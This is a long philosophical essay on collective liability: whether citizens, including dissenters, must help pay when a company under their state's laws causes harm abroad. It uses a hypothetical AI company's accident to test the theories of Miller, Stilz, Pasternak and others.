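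The twins example has little bearing on the AI company, since everybody knows whose system did the damage. Steinhoff's objection that the mob is an arbitrary choice of group matters more. He points out that it could be divided into three smaller mobs, of attackers, shouters and runners, each of which did different harm. Someone could likewise send the residual bill to the company's customers around the world, or to the region where it has its offices. To justify billing the whole nation and nobody else, a defender of the tax would need a reason to single it out, most plausibly that the host state made the laws under which the company worked.

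A taxi ride is a counterexample to the cooperative practice model. A passenger directs the driver to a pub the driver doesn't know. Both benefit from the trip, both can influence the route, and both know that driving puts pedestrians at some risk. The driver is then distracted by something on the sidewalk and runs over someone on a crosswalk. The passenger plainly owes the pedestrian nothing, so benefit and influence are not enough to make a participant liable.

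I would not expect Miller to dispute the verdict.

Miller could say that people are responsible only if they had influence over whatever caused the harm. The passenger chose the route but had no influence over whether the driver watched the road. The workers in the river firm did have such influence, because they voted on the polluting process itself. Passengers also already pay for accidents indirectly, because part of each fare goes toward the driver's insurance. If the town's taxi users had voted to let drivers go uninsured to make fares cheaper, and the driver had no money, it would be less obvious that the passengers owe nothing. This case is closer to that of a country that rejected compulsory insurance for AI companies.

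Steinhoff gives a similar case in which Bob joins civil rights protests in the American South, knowing they will provoke the Ku Klux Klan, and the Klan murders a protester. Bob benefits from the movement and has a say in it, but he does not owe compensation for the murder. Miller could answer that the murder was an attack on the movement, not one of its costs.

This answer is harder to give for the Sunday Afternoon Club, whose members vote each week on how to spend the day. They usually play sport and then go to a bar, where a member named Lee starts a fight about every third time. The others never join in and always try to calm him down. Wong, who pays his fees and enjoys the outings, has repeatedly voted to expel Lee and lost. He benefits from the club, has a fair chance to influence it, and can foresee the fights. Steinhoff concludes that Lee alone is liable for the injuries, and that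 the model is therefore wrong.

Whether this refutes Miller depends on whether the fights result from the club's practice or are Lee's private acts. The river firm's chemicals came out of the process that paid everyone's wages. Lee's punches add nothing to the outings, and he would presumably throw them if he drank alone. To that extent the fights are his own acts, and Miller's model does not cover them. But the club also decided to keep bringing a man who fights to places where he could hurt people. If Lee has no money to pay for a stranger's dental treatment, it seems too quick to say that he alone is responsible, because the members voted to keep him.

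Wong still seems innocent, perhaps because he gains nothing from Lee's presence. But if the majority kept Lee because he paid for everyone's drinks, and Wong accepted those drinks every Sunday while voting against Lee, Wong would look much more like the outvoted worker with the higher wage. He might then owe the stranger something, though probably no more than the price of the drinks.

If an AI company's owners are asked to pay for its accident, the case is like the chemicals, because the accident arose from the business that earns their profits. If the citizens are asked to pay, the company is more like Lee, a member of their society who acts on his own account and whom the majority has declined to restrain. The resemblance to Lee is close if the company broke the law by faking its safety tests. But if the legislature knew about a risk and permitted it for the sake of the investment, the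 citizens are more like the club that let Lee buy the drinks.

Steinhoff also attacks Miller's argument from democracy. Democratic procedures need people to comply, he says, but people may comply because they fear jail, and even those who feel bound by a vote may be mistaken. He doesn't think a pedestrian has to wait at a red light on a deserted street just because the majority wants him to. He also questions Miller's exception for outrageous decisions. Suppose Steinhoff opposes and disobeys both a ban on jaywalking and a policy of genocide. On Miller's account, he is liable for the harm if the ban makes doctors reach their patients too late, but not for the genocide, even though he behaved the same way in both cases.

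Miller can explain the difference by saying that a majority has the authority to regulate traffic but not to commit genocide. An awkward result is that victims of the worst decisions can make claims against fewer people than victims of ordinary ones.

Steinhoff's rule is that voting for a crime makes a person liable and voting against it does not. If the taxpayers themselves had rejected the insurance law by 55 percent to 45 in a referendum, then under this rule the 55 million who voted to reject it would each owe about 545 dollars of the missing 30 billion. A secret ballot would make it impossible to know whom to charge. Steinhoff would say that this administrative problem can't make the other 45 million responsible, but he would have to accept that in practice the victims often get nothing from either group.

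### Whether citizens belong to the state that acts

In *Not in Their Name* (2019), Holly Lawford-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about citizens, though she accepts that a state is a group agent. She takes the state to consist only of its institutions and the people who work in them (roughly 300,000 in Australia), which excludes ordinary citizens.

Lawford-Smith considers increasingly loose definitions of a group agent. On the strictest, a group must be able to reach conclusions that most of its members don't share, and to keep its views consistent over time. Citizens who decided everything by referendum would fail both tests, because they could not depart from the majority view and might vote for lower taxes in spring, higher spending in summer and a balanced budget in the fall. A looser definition requires only that members be jointly committed to what the group does. Citizens may be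 jointly committed to something as general as the rule of law, but hardly to a particular policy on AI testing. On the loosest definition, members need only see themselves as playing a part in a common project. Many citizens do, but Lawford-Smith argues that such a loose group lacks the control over its choices that a moral agent needs. On her account, then, citizens are not part of the agent that can be culpable.

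Lawford-Smith holds state employees culpable in proportion to their role, so a mail clerk is far less culpable for a cruel border policy than the head of the border patrol. Critics have pointed out that the clerk then seems little different from an ordinary citizen, who also keeps the state running by obeying its laws and paying taxes. She answers that the clerk chose to take the job, while most citizens have no real choice about belonging to the state. This is a good answer, but it makes her argument depend on choice rather than membership.

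She also considers whether citizens are responsible because they elect the government, or complicit because they support it. She rejects both, arguing that no single citizen's vote or taxes make a difference to what the state does. Her example is Arapeta, a New Zealander who votes and canvasses for the Green Party but, in her view, isn't complicit in what it does in office. This is more lenient than the view of Steinhoff, who would hold a person liable for voting for a crime. It may be too lenient. Suppose a thousand people each give $10 to hire a thug to beat someone up, and he would have done it for $9,000. No single gift made a difference, but it would be strange to say that none of the donors had anything to do with the assault.

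Lawford-Smith writes mainly about culpability, and she leaves open the possibility that citizens might owe something on other grounds. Citizens will probably have to contribute if the residual bill is to be paid. Dividing 40 billion dollars among 300,000 officials would cost each of them about 133,000 dollars, and if the state pays from its treasury instead, it spends its citizens' taxes.

### Nobody chooses where to be born

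Another objection to charging citizens is that who pays depends on luck. Suppose two babies are born on the same night, a mile apart, on either side of a border. Twenty-five years later, one is billed for an AI accident and the other isn't, though neither did anything to bring this about. In *Responsible Nations* (2009), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises the underlying worry about Miller's view, on which a person can share responsibility for an outcome she did not control, even if she made sacrifices to oppose the policy behind it. He argues that Miller's two models do not support so strong a conclusion.

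In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller answers a related charge from the philosopher Nils Holtug, that inequalities between nations are "morally arbitrary". Miller says a feature can be arbitrary either because nobody chose it or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. Nobody chooses their eye color, but it is relevant to who gets a part if the film script calls for a blue-eyed character. So the fact that people don't choose their nationality does not show that nationality is irrelevant to what they owe. This is correct, and it blocks a quick version of the luck objection, but Miller still needs his models, or a better argument, to show that nationality is relevant to paying for an accident.

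Children are the hardest case for Miller. A five-year-old did not choose her country, had no vote on the insurance law, and could not have campaigned for it. She pays no income tax now, but if the government borrows the 40 billion over 30 years, she will help repay it. In the reply to Holtug, Miller accepts that people born after a collective decision bear the effects of something "for which they were not responsible". He thinks this is unavoidable if nations are to make their own choices. One nation may choose economic growth and another a steady economy to protect the environment, and the children of both will live with the result.

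A compensation bill differs in that the government decides how to raise the money. It could collect the whole sum within a year from people who were adult citizens when the law failed. The five-year-old would not have to pay, but her parents would have less to spend on her, as Lewis said of Locke's soldiers and their families. So a government can reduce the burden on children but not remove it.

Recent immigrants have a different complaint. An engineer who moved to the host country a month after the accident had no more control over the accident than the child did, but she chose to come. She is arguably like someone who buys into a partnership and takes on its existing debts along with its assets. The comparison is reasonable if she could have found out about the debt and had good alternatives, but it fails for a refugee who went to the only country that would take him. Citizenship alone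 is therefore a poor guide to who can complain about bad luck, and a theory that relies on choice will have to treat some newcomers differently from others.

### If innocent citizens do not pay, innocent victims do

The usual reply to all these objections is that liability is not blame, which answers some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "collective responsibility" implies blameworthiness in most contexts, and much of the case made by Lewis, Narveson and Lawford-Smith is that citizens do not deserve blame. A defender of the tax can agree. Steinhoff is harder to answer because he denies that Wong owes any money, even if paying it implies no blame.

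Defenders also point out that innocent people often pay for public obligations. When a government sells 30-year bonds, people who were not yet born help to repay them. When a police car hits a pedestrian and a court orders the city to pay, the money comes from residents who voted against the mayor as well as those who voted for her. Very few people think the pedestrian should collect only from the mayor's supporters. A consistent individualist could hold that view, but individualism would then require sweeping changes to public finance, which most people would take as a reason to doubt it.

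However, the comparison with the AI company is imperfect. Bonds often pay for roads and schools that later taxpayers use, whereas an accident abroad gives them no such benefit. Unlike the police officer, who was working for the city, the AI company was working for its shareholders. Paying court judgments from taxes shows that citizens can owe a share of the state's debts without being at fault, but it does not settle whether a private company's debt ever becomes one of those debts.

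Steinhoff complains that Miller blurs the line between perpetrators and bystanders. The strongest reply is that the victims are bystanders too. Once the company has run out of money, excusing every innocent citizen leaves each innocent foreigner with a much heavier loss. An individualist who says that no one should suffer for what others did has to explain why this protects the taxpayer and not the person whose savings disappeared. He might answer that taking money from someone is worse than failing to relieve a loss. That is a serious position, but it is a view about property and taxation and does not follow from the claim that only individuals can be responsible.

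The argument depends on who the victims are, and it would favor the taxpayers if the host country were poor and the losses fell mainly on wealthy investors. It also requires that the money reach the people who were hurt. Steinhoff observes that if groups can owe compensation as groups, it should also be possible to pay compensation to groups, including members who merely identify with the injured. A transfer from one treasury to another could likewise fail to reach the victims, because the foreign government could spend the 40 billion on something else.

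More importantly, the argument from innocent victims may show only that someone should pay. Suppose an earthquake rather than an AI system had done the same damage in the same countries. The victims would be just as innocent and the money would help them just as much, yet nobody would say that the host country's taxpayers in particular owed it. So the argument cannot show that the company's compatriots, rather than anyone else, should pay.

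There are practical reasons to make the host state's citizens pay. Their state already has a tax system, which the world as a whole does not, and a country that expects to pay for accidents has a motive to prevent them. These are reasons for adopting a rule, and a citizen who spent years demanding stricter inspections could accept them and still ask why the rule should apply to her. The answer has to start from the fact that the company, unlike an earthquake, operated under laws that the host state made and could have changed. This connects the damage to the state, but it connects the damage to an outvoted citizen only if the state was acting for her when it made those laws, in a sense strong enough to justify making her pay.

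## Liability through democratic authorization

The political theorist Anna Stilz argues that a decent democratic state does act for its citizens in this sense, including those who voted against what it did. Her 2011 article *Collective Responsibility and the State* begins with the usual justification for passing a company's debts on to its members, which is that they chose to join. A shareholder bought her shares and can sell them. But Stilz calls a state "an involuntary incorporated group", a phrase quoted in Steinhoff's *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*. Someone who wanted to belong to no state would have nowhere to live.

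If choice were the only ground for liability, most citizens would therefore owe nothing. Stilz fears that states would then become "responsibility-laundering machines", which do grave harm that nobody has to pay for. Steinhoff answers that the opposite policy might turn them into "scapegoating machines", which charge people for things they are not responsible for. Stilz told him that she mentions the victims only to explain why it is worth looking for a ground of liability. The ground itself must come from elsewhere, and it needs to support only liability without blame, which she calls task-responsibility.

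### One interpreter of everyone's rights

Stilz looks for the basis of citizens' liability in political obligation, the moral duty to obey the law. She follows Kant in holding that everyone has an equal right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary wills. People disagree in good faith about what this right covers. For example, one neighbor may think it lets him run a noisy workshop at night, while another thinks it protects her sleep. If each enforces their own view, the stronger one wins and the weaker one is subject to the other's will. Huseby, in *How Should Citizens’ Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?*, compares this to a match between two teams that both accept the offside rule but still need a referee, even one who sometimes gets it wrong.

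People therefore need a single public body to interpret their rights. Where a state does this credibly, Stilz thinks each citizen has a moral reason to accept its rulings, whether or not she ever agreed to join. The consent is hypothetical, in that people could endorse the state "in a moment of calm reflection". Stilz then adds Thomas Hobbes's idea that citizens are the authors of what their state does because the rights it exercises are theirs. This means they must also take responsibility for what it does in exercising those rights.

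A state can speak for people in this way only if it protects them from violence, guarantees basic subsistence and freedom of belief and expression, treats them equally in its private law, and gives them a democratic voice and vote. If it does, a citizen cannot escape liability by disagreeing with a particular decision, because people need a common interpreter for the cases where they disagree. This deals with the outvoted citizen more directly than Miller's example of the river firm, since Stilz requires only that the state credibly interpret the citizen's rights, not that she benefited from the practice that did the damage.

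Stilz compares the state to a guardian who acts on behalf of a ward. Suppose a guardian manages an orphan's inheritance and rents a shop in her name. If the shop fails, the rent comes out of her money, even though she did not choose him and might have picked a better location. If he uses the money to finance a robbery, he is no longer acting as her guardian, and he alone is responsible for the robbery.

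An unjust war looks more like the robbery than the shop, since citizens have no right to wage one and so their state cannot exercise such a right for them. Stilz replies that citizens do have a right to defend themselves, and that somebody has to judge when a threat is serious enough. If their state reasonably judges that a hostile regime threatens them with weapons of mass destruction and goes to war, the citizens are liable for the war even if the judgment was badly mistaken. She applies this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Huseby, she considers the war aggressive and probably illegal, but still holds that American citizens owe a share of the compensation due to Iraqis. Even Americans who marched against the war would owe a share, though nobody could blame them for the war.

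Stilz exempts citizens whose own rights the state denied. Before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, the United States treated its Black citizens as second-class and kept many of them from voting. Stilz regards them as victims of state policy who did not authorize it, so some citizens can authorize a state while others do not. The same reasoning raises a question about the foreign engineer in the AI case, who would help pay through an ordinary income tax even though she lacks the democratic voice that the theory requires.

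John Parrish's *Collective responsibility and the state* (2009), published two years before Stilz's work of the same title, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. People need defense, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic services to live what Parrish calls "acceptably commodious lives", and only a state can supply them. Anyone who needs these things counts as authorizing the state, which makes citizens the principals and the state their agent, as with a client and her lawyer. The authorization is general, so the state does not have to ask again before each decision. It also covers some of the dangers that come with the kind of state people need, since a government with an army strong enough to defend them can also start a war. Huseby reports that Parrish makes opponents of a war liable for less than its supporters, but that only an irrevocable break with the state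 frees anyone completely. On this view, the campaigner against the AI company would owe less than the company's supporters.

### When the agent exceeds its mandate

Huseby accepts that a principal can owe money for what her agent does, but he thinks Stilz and Parrish stretch the idea too far. If I let an investor manage my savings and she buys a stock that falls, I bear the loss, but if she trades on inside information behind my back, I am not liable just because I hired her. Holding me liable would make it very risky to use an agent, and innocent clients would pay for the schemes of crooked agents. By the same logic, a state that wages an illegal war has gone beyond its mandate. Stilz and Parrish cannot easily condemn the Iraq War as illegal and also say that American citizens authorized it.

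They might reply that people need a state so badly that they must accept its faults. Huseby answers that although people would rather have a minimally acceptable state than none, they would prefer a decent state to either, meaning one that sincerely tries to respect international law and the principles of just war. If preferring some state to none is enough to authorize the state, preferring a decent one should limit what the state is authorized to do.

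This is a strong objection, though ordinary law holds principals liable more readily than the investor example suggests. An employer normally has to pay when her delivery driver speeds on the job and hits a cyclist, even if she told all her drivers to keep to the limit. But the usual reasons for making her pay are that she profits from the deliveries, chooses and supervises the drivers, and can insure against accidents, not that she authorized the speeding. The example therefore shows that principals can be liable for their agents' misconduct, but it does not undermine Huseby's point about authorization.

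Huseby admits that it is hard to say exactly where a state's mandate ends. He allows that citizens might still be liable for an unjust act that their state committed in complete good faith. He also allows that if a referendum approved ethnic cleansing, the citizens, or at least those who voted for it, would have authorized it directly.

He also sees a dilemma in Stilz's treatment of racist states. If white Americans authorized the state that oppressed their Black compatriots, then a state can be legitimate enough to bind its citizens while denying some of them equality, which Stilz's conditions seem to rule out. If they did not authorize it, because nobody has a moral reason to support such a state, then they are not liable as citizens, and its victims may get little or nothing from the people best placed to compensate them.

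### An agency that nobody joined

Steinhoff challenges an earlier step in the theory by denying that needing a protector amounts to authorizing one. He imagines a Philosopher's Protection Agency that lists him as a member against his will, charges him fees and punishes anyone who does not pay. The agency keeps him alive, and does so better than his state. It reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbor has bought a gun to kill him, and takes the gun away. Steinhoff says that Stilz's principle would require him to help compensate the neighbor, although he never authorized the agency to do anything.

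Stilz told Steinhoff that she relies here more on Kant than on Hobbes, so the duty to support a state comes from respect for other people's freedom and not from self-interest. Steinhoff therefore changes his example to a Foreigner's Protection Agency that makes him respect the rights of foreigners, and he still thinks he owes nothing for its mistakes. He argues that letting members elect the agency's leaders would not change this. An Italian restaurant owner who votes for the next Godfather is choosing the lesser evil and does not authorize the extortion by voting.

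A defender of Stilz can point out that neither agency is a common judge. The philosophers' agency decides a dispute between its member and an outsider who has no say in it, whereas a state decides disputes among people who are all subject to its courts and can all vote. This difference explains why citizens should accept the state's rulings about each other, but it does much less to justify rulings about foreigners. Foreigners have no vote in the host state, and its parliament is no more a common judge between them and its citizens than the agency was between Steinhoff and his neighbor. Steinhoff similarly says that a state's treatment of outsiders does not become a reasonable interpretation of its citizens' rights just because the state guarantees those citizens every liberty on Stilz's list.

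Steinhoff also calls most of the theory redundant. If citizens have a duty to obey a democratic state, they must pay a tax for foreign victims whether or not their state ever harmed anyone. If the state forbids them to pay, they must obey that too. Task-responsibility would then matter only where the state leaves the choice to them. Stilz replies that when a state fails to set up a compensation scheme, its citizens have a duty to campaign for one, or perhaps to pay on their own initiative.

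Her reply seems right about campaigning. Her case is also helped by the fact that people sometimes have a duty to pay unfair taxes. Even if citizens must pay the 400-dollar bill, legislators still need a reason to send it. The authorization theory, if it works, gives a reason to think this tax is fair.

### A careful license and a buried report

In the first case, a host state regulates its AI industry carefully. The regulator publishes its tests of the company's system, listens to critics, and grants a license because a major accident looks very unlikely, but one happens anyway. Deciding which risks people may impose on one another is a large part of interpreting their rights, so on Stilz's theory the license would plausibly count as an act of all the citizens, including those who wanted a ban. The same would apply to parliament's rejection of compulsory insurance if it had made a reasonable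 judgment about the danger.

This does not yet justify a bill for 400 dollars. The citizens have authorized the license but not the company's own decisions, and the theory makes them liable only for what their state owes. A state that took reasonable care may have done nothing wrong. In that case, its citizens have no public debt to share unless the state owes the victims something for another reason, such as a promise to cover accidents regardless of fault.

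Now suppose the regulator's tests show that the system could corrupt the records of foreign banks, and a minister hides the report to protect investment. The state clearly bears some responsibility. But the minister was not interpreting anyone's rights when he hid the danger from the people who would have wanted to judge it, and on Huseby's account he exceeded his mandate. Stilz and Parrish both think that authorization survives dishonesty by officials up to a limit, but neither says clearly where that limit is.

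A state that openly ignores warnings falls somewhere between these two. If parliament hears the regulator's evidence and votes for the license without discussing it, citizens at least know what is being done in their name and can object. But such a decision is hard to call a reasonable judgment, so the theory gives only weak support for making those who objected bear the costs.

Oddly, citizens may become less liable the worse their state behaves. Victims of an honest mistake could call on the citizens to help pay whatever the state owed, while victims of a cover-up would have claims only against a minister and a few officials, who could not pay 40 billion dollars. Deceived citizens have a better complaint than informed ones, but it is against their government, and it is not obvious why the foreigners their government harmed should bear the cost.

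Stilz could avoid this result by saying that citizens authorize a constitution as a whole, so one buried report does not cancel the authorization. She writes that citizens authorize a state with a suitable constitution even when they disagree with its acts. But if that covered every abuse, citizens would be authorizing whatever such a state did, which she and Parrish both reject.

### Making citizens pay because it helps

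Huseby proposes a second theory for such cases, where authorization fails. It starts from a principle he takes from Simon Caney's work on climate change, that those who can afford to pay should do so when those who did the harm cannot or will not. Since ability to pay does not by itself single out the citizens of the state that did the harm, Huseby adds that people who expect to be charged for their state's wrongs have a reason to keep it in check. Stilz mentions this incentive as a reason to want a theory of liability, but Huseby treats it as itself a ground of liability.

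The remaining consideration is fair distribution. Huseby would first ask whether the citizens can afford to pay. If they can, and others are not much better placed, they should pay to the extent that charging them will improve how their state behaves. If charging them will not improve it, or if they are too poor, he would look for other people who can afford to pay. He also compares the citizens with the victims, since he doubts that poor citizens should compensate people who are still richer than they are after the harm.

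In the invented case, ability to pay and fair distribution both favor charging the taxpayers of a rich host country for the losses, except perhaps those of wealthy investment funds. The effect on incentives is harder to assess. If the chance of such an accident is 1 percent a year, the expected annual cost is 4 dollars per taxpayer, which will not change many votes, but 400 million dollars for the treasury, which a finance ministry would notice. So the threat of a bill probably works mainly by giving officials a reason to demand insurance and inspections, rather than by worrying voters. Huseby adds that outsiders who can put pressure on a state may be liable too. A country that supplies the company's chips, for instance, could have more influence over it than most of the host state's voters do.

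The buried report is less of a problem for this theory than for authorization. Voters cannot act on a report they have never seen, but if they knew they would have to pay for the consequences, they would have a reason to insist beforehand on independent inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. Liability deters much less when nobody could have foreseen the accident, and Huseby's procedure may then pass the cost to whoever can best afford it, wherever they live. His second theory's case for charging the host state's taxpayers is therefore strongest when their government was careless or dishonest, which is roughly where the first theory's case is weakest.

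The drawback is that the campaigner must pay because charging people like her is useful, even though she already did everything the incentive was supposed to make her do. Huseby accepts that this is bad luck for her, but replies that the victims have usually had worse luck.

Philip Pettit also defends holding a people responsible on the grounds that doing so has good effects. Parents often treat children as responsible before the children fully are, because this teaches them self-control. Pettit thinks that treating a people as responsible before it controls its government can likewise help it gain that control. If outsiders blame only the rulers for an atrocity, they miss a chance to give everyone else a reason to challenge those rulers and change the constitution. His example is the German people's responsibility for Nazi crimes.

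Tinnevelt (2009), in *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*, points out that the comparison with children also shows where the argument fails. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wetting his pants may help to train him, but it is senseless to hold him responsible for being unable to read. A people whose rulers coerce or manipulate it may be just as unable to learn to control them, and punishing it could even be counterproductive. The Dutch of today cannot learn to control the slave traders of the seventeenth century either. Pettit accepts that his argument applies only where people have some room to keep their government in check. In a democracy they usually do, even if a particular report was hidden from them. Pettit is defending moral responsibility, which carries blame, so making citizens pay through taxes without blaming them ought to be easier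 to justify on the same grounds.

Tinnevelt also asks whether a dissenter can free herself of responsibility by speaking out or has to leave. Parrish would free her completely only if she broke with the state for good. That fits badly with the purpose of teaching a people to control its government, because it gives the citizens most willing to challenge the government a reason to leave.

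## Liability through taking part in the state, and its limits in undemocratic countries

Avia Pasternak, a political philosopher at the University of Maryland, argues in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) that a citizen who would leave her country if she could do so without undue hardship is free of its debts, even if she stays. Like Stilz, she thinks that citizens who opposed a policy usually owe a share of what it costs. But Stilz bases this liability on whether the state credibly protects a citizen's rights, while Pasternak bases it on what the citizen does for the state and whether she does it willingly.

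### Doing one's part

In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, a short summary of the book, Pasternak starts from ordinary cases of people acting together. They do this when each intends to do her part toward a shared goal. Anyone who contributes is entitled to some of what the group produces, and must also help put right the harm it does.

The idea of "inclusive authorship" comes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, and its conditions are easy to meet. An inclusive author is a participant, perhaps a very minor one, who can truthfully say "we did this". Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, mentions Pasternak's example of a pacifist scientist who works in a laboratory that the defense ministry funds. Pasternak counts her as an inclusive author of what the military does if she knows that her work helps it, even if the military could manage without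 her.

Most citizens of a democracy do something comparable when they pay taxes, obey the law and vote. They help the state make decisions and carry them out, knowing that it will sometimes decide against them. Pasternak concludes that citizens take part even in policies they oppose or have never heard of, as long as they support the state in general. In polls, more than 90 percent of Spaniards opposed their government's decision to join the Iraq War in 2003. Schwenkenbecher points out that Pasternak's view would still allow Spain to charge them for compensation to Iraqis, on top of what the war had already cost them.

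Pasternak calls people who are liable in this way genuinely intentional citizens. First, such a citizen must take part knowingly, either intending to do her part or at least recognizing that what she does helps the state to function. Second, her participation must be genuine, which means that she could stop without unreasonable hardship and doesn't, or that she can't stop but would carry on even if she could. John Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he is delighted to see. The man can't leave, but he stays willingly, and Pasternak thinks most citizens of democracies are in much the same position.

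Pasternak answers the objection that nobody chooses where to be born by comparing citizenship to belonging to a family or a religion. Few people chose their family or religion, yet many feel strongly attached to them and believe that they have duties because of them. She thinks they do have these duties, unless they experience the membership as alien or forced on them.

To explain why a participant should pay for a result she did not want, Pasternak compares acting to placing a bet. A person who acts takes credit if things go well by luck and bears the loss if they go badly. When she acts with others, she also gives up some control over the result. Pasternak writes that joining a collective act commits us to "accepting a potential share of the consequences" (quoted in Collins, *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*).

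Collins doubts this, because people usually join with others to gain control over something they could not affect alone. Joining is therefore more like trying to improve the odds than like gambling. Suppose ten neighbors clear dead trees from the hill above their houses, and one drops a trunk on a parked car. None could have cleared the hill alone, so each gained some control over whether it burns. But each also lost some control over what happened there, because nine other people were using chainsaws. Most people would probably expect the neighbors to share the repair bill.

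Collins's point is a stronger objection to making the campaigner who opposes the AI company pay. She votes and lobbies to make an accident less likely. If officials ignore her and the accident happens, it is odd to tell her that she gambled and lost, because although she took part in the state, she didn't bet on it being careless.

### Where equal sharing comes in

Pasternak does not recommend equal sharing among participants as the first resort. Collins lays out her grounds for charging people as a checklist, to be worked through in order:

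1. People pay in proportion to how much they are personally to blame, if that is practical.
2. If the state did wrong in a reasonable attempt to protect its residents' rights, the residents share the cost roughly equally.
3. If the residents are rich and the wrong was egregious, they again share it equally.
4. If some residents benefited from the wrong, those residents pay.
5. If the residents have a special association with the victims, they all share equally. Pasternak applies this only to wrongs a state does at home.
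6. If none of these grounds applies, the genuinely intentional citizens share the cost equally.

Pasternak thinks the first ground is almost never practical, because too few people are blameworthy enough to cover the whole loss, looking for them can divide a society, and the search uses money the state needs for its other duties. *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (І. Н., 2026), a Belarusian-language review of the book, illustrates the choice with postwar Germany, which could have taken the compensation for Nazi crimes from former party members but took it from the whole population. According to the review, Pasternak sympathizes with people who would prefer to divide the cost according to blame, but defends equal sharing as the lesser evil. The review also reports Solmu Anttila's objection that Pasternak never says how expensive the search must be before a state may give it up.

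Collins also questions the third ground. If people should pay because they are rich, the richest should surely pay the most, and it is unclear why this should apply only to egregious wrongs. She would also widen the fifth ground, because living in the state that wronged a foreigner is itself a kind of association with him, and perhaps only that state's residents can repair its relationship with him. A rich third country could donate enough to replace a family's lost savings, but the country responsible would still not have made amends.

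Under the checklist, the minister who hid the regulator's report and the officials who helped him would pay first, but they could not cover 40 billion dollars. If the country is rich and the deception counts as egregious, the residents as a whole would pay next. Otherwise, the next to pay would be the people who gained from the deception, such as shareholders who had already taken large dividends. Participants would share equally only the cost that remained.

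Whether citizens took part in this policy depends on how deeply the state deceived them. Pasternak distinguishes shallow secrets, such as ordinary intelligence operations, from deep ones, which undermine citizens' authorship by hiding activities that they would no longer regard as part of their common project. The buried report could be a shallow secret, because every government keeps some technical assessments confidential, or a deep one, because voters who believed that their regulator was keeping foreign banks safe were mistaken about what the state was doing. If it was deep, Pasternak's sixth ground has the same awkward result as Stilz's theory, which is that the victims of a lie can hold fewer people liable than the victims of an honest mistake.

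### What the surveys measure

Pasternak's theory makes liability depend partly on people's states of mind, so she uses large attitude surveys, which include questions such as how attached people feel to their country. From the answers, she infers that genuinely intentional citizenship is extremely common in democracies.

The inference is weak because someone can be strongly attached to a country and still want to leave it. Collins suggests that people may accept their attachment as fate rather than endorse it as a choice. According to І. Н., Anttila similarly argues that people can feel attached without understanding and accepting the duties of membership. Anttila adds that willingness comes in degrees, which makes it an odd basis for charging everyone the same. A better survey would ask whether people would stay if they could move abroad with their family and find equally good work. Even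 then, a doctor who would emigrate for a higher salary need not feel that her citizenship is forced on her.

In the surveys, members of some groups often feel differently, including national minorities, such as Scots, Catalans and Quebecers, and groups their state has oppressed, such as African Americans. Collins adds Indigenous Australians and Māori. By Pasternak's reasoning, an equal tax infringes the rights of people who are not willing participants, but she thinks the infringement can be justified. Collins is less confident that anyone could justify it to people whom the state alienated, sometimes by force, and her doubt seems reasonable. In the AI case, the state would have to tell a man whose grandparents it drove off their land that he owes 400 dollars because most of his neighbors are content to live there.

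A theory based on attitudes can also excuse the wrong people. Schwenkenbecher mentions professional criminals, who rely on the rule of law while secretly breaking it and have no intention of contributing to the state, and people who believe, against the evidence, that their government invented a disease to control them. Members of the Red Army Faction, the West German terrorist group, felt deeply alienated although most came from middle-class families. All of them would seem to owe nothing, while a nurse who pays her taxes and likes her country would have to share the costs. Schwenkenbecher proposes that alienation should excuse people only if they have taken proper care in judging their relationship with the state.

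Counting only reasonable alienation would help, but it changes the theory, because liability then depends largely on how the state treated a person and not on how she feels about it. Pasternak already moves in this direction when she discusses Qatar, where 100 percent of respondents saw themselves as part of their country. She doubts that this figure reflects willing participation, since Qatar is not a democracy. She therefore discounts an answer in Qatar that counts as evidence in Sweden, because of the political conditions under which people gave it.

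### Belonging, taking part and playing fair

Steinhoff thinks that Pasternak confuses belonging to a group with taking part in what it does. He was responding to a 2013 article in which she set four conditions for liability, but his objection applies equally to the book. A soldier who willingly belongs to a battalion may be on leave when it commits a war crime. He took no part in the crime, and it seems wrong to make him compensate the victims.

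Pasternak can reply that a taxpayer never fully stops taking part, because her money helps pay for whatever the state does next. Steinhoff's jury example is harder for her to answer. In it, a country's law frees a defendant if the jury cannot agree. One juror votes to convict a man who is a serial killer, the other eleven vote to acquit, and the man goes free and kills again. The lone juror took part knowingly and willingly, and his presence helped the jury to function, yet he owes the victim's widow nothing. If the courts did owe her something, it would come out of public funds, and the twelve jurors would not be billed separately. Taking part in a decision is therefore not enough to create a debt.

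In another of his examples, a corporation with a private army invades weak states. As a publicity stunt, it lets anyone in the world join and vote for its chief executive. Two Sudanese women join to support the least bad candidate, who wins and then invades Liberia. Steinhoff finds it absurd that the Liberians could claim compensation from the two women, who joined to protect people in weak states like Liberia. The women resemble the campaigner against the AI company, except that they received nothing from the corporation, whereas she has had schools, courts and hospitals from her state all her life.

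This difference suggests another ground for charging her, which some critics of Pasternak prefer. The principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart formulated in 1955, holds that people who enjoy the benefits of a cooperative scheme should accept a fair share of its burdens. To last, a state must honor its debts, including compensation. Citizens then owe a share for the same reason they owe taxes, whatever their attitudes. Fair play also deals better with the criminal and the conspiracy theorist, because they use the roads and the courts like everyone else.

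Its best-known difficulty is that people receive many benefits they never asked for. Robert Nozick imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns providing a day of entertainment. One resident has enjoyed listening at his window, but Nozick denies that he must give up a day when his turn comes. The objection is weaker against a state, since nearly everyone needs clean water and protection from violence. But it gives some reason to tie a citizen's share to what she gets from the state. Someone whom the police harass and the schools neglect would then owe less than 400 dollars, and perhaps nothing.

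Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice also bases responsibility on what citizens contribute to, but payment is not its main remedy. As Zheng (2018) summarizes it, everyone who contributes causally to the social processes that produce an injustice bears some responsibility for it. Zheng herself would assign the responsibility through people's roles, as parents, colleagues, employers or citizens. For Young, the responsibility is forward-looking, and people meet it mainly by joining others to change the structure. Under an account like this, the AI company's engineers, its customers abroad and the host state's voters have different things to do. What the campaigner has already done also counts, which it does not under Pasternak's theory. But the account does not explain how a finance minister should raise 40 billion dollars.

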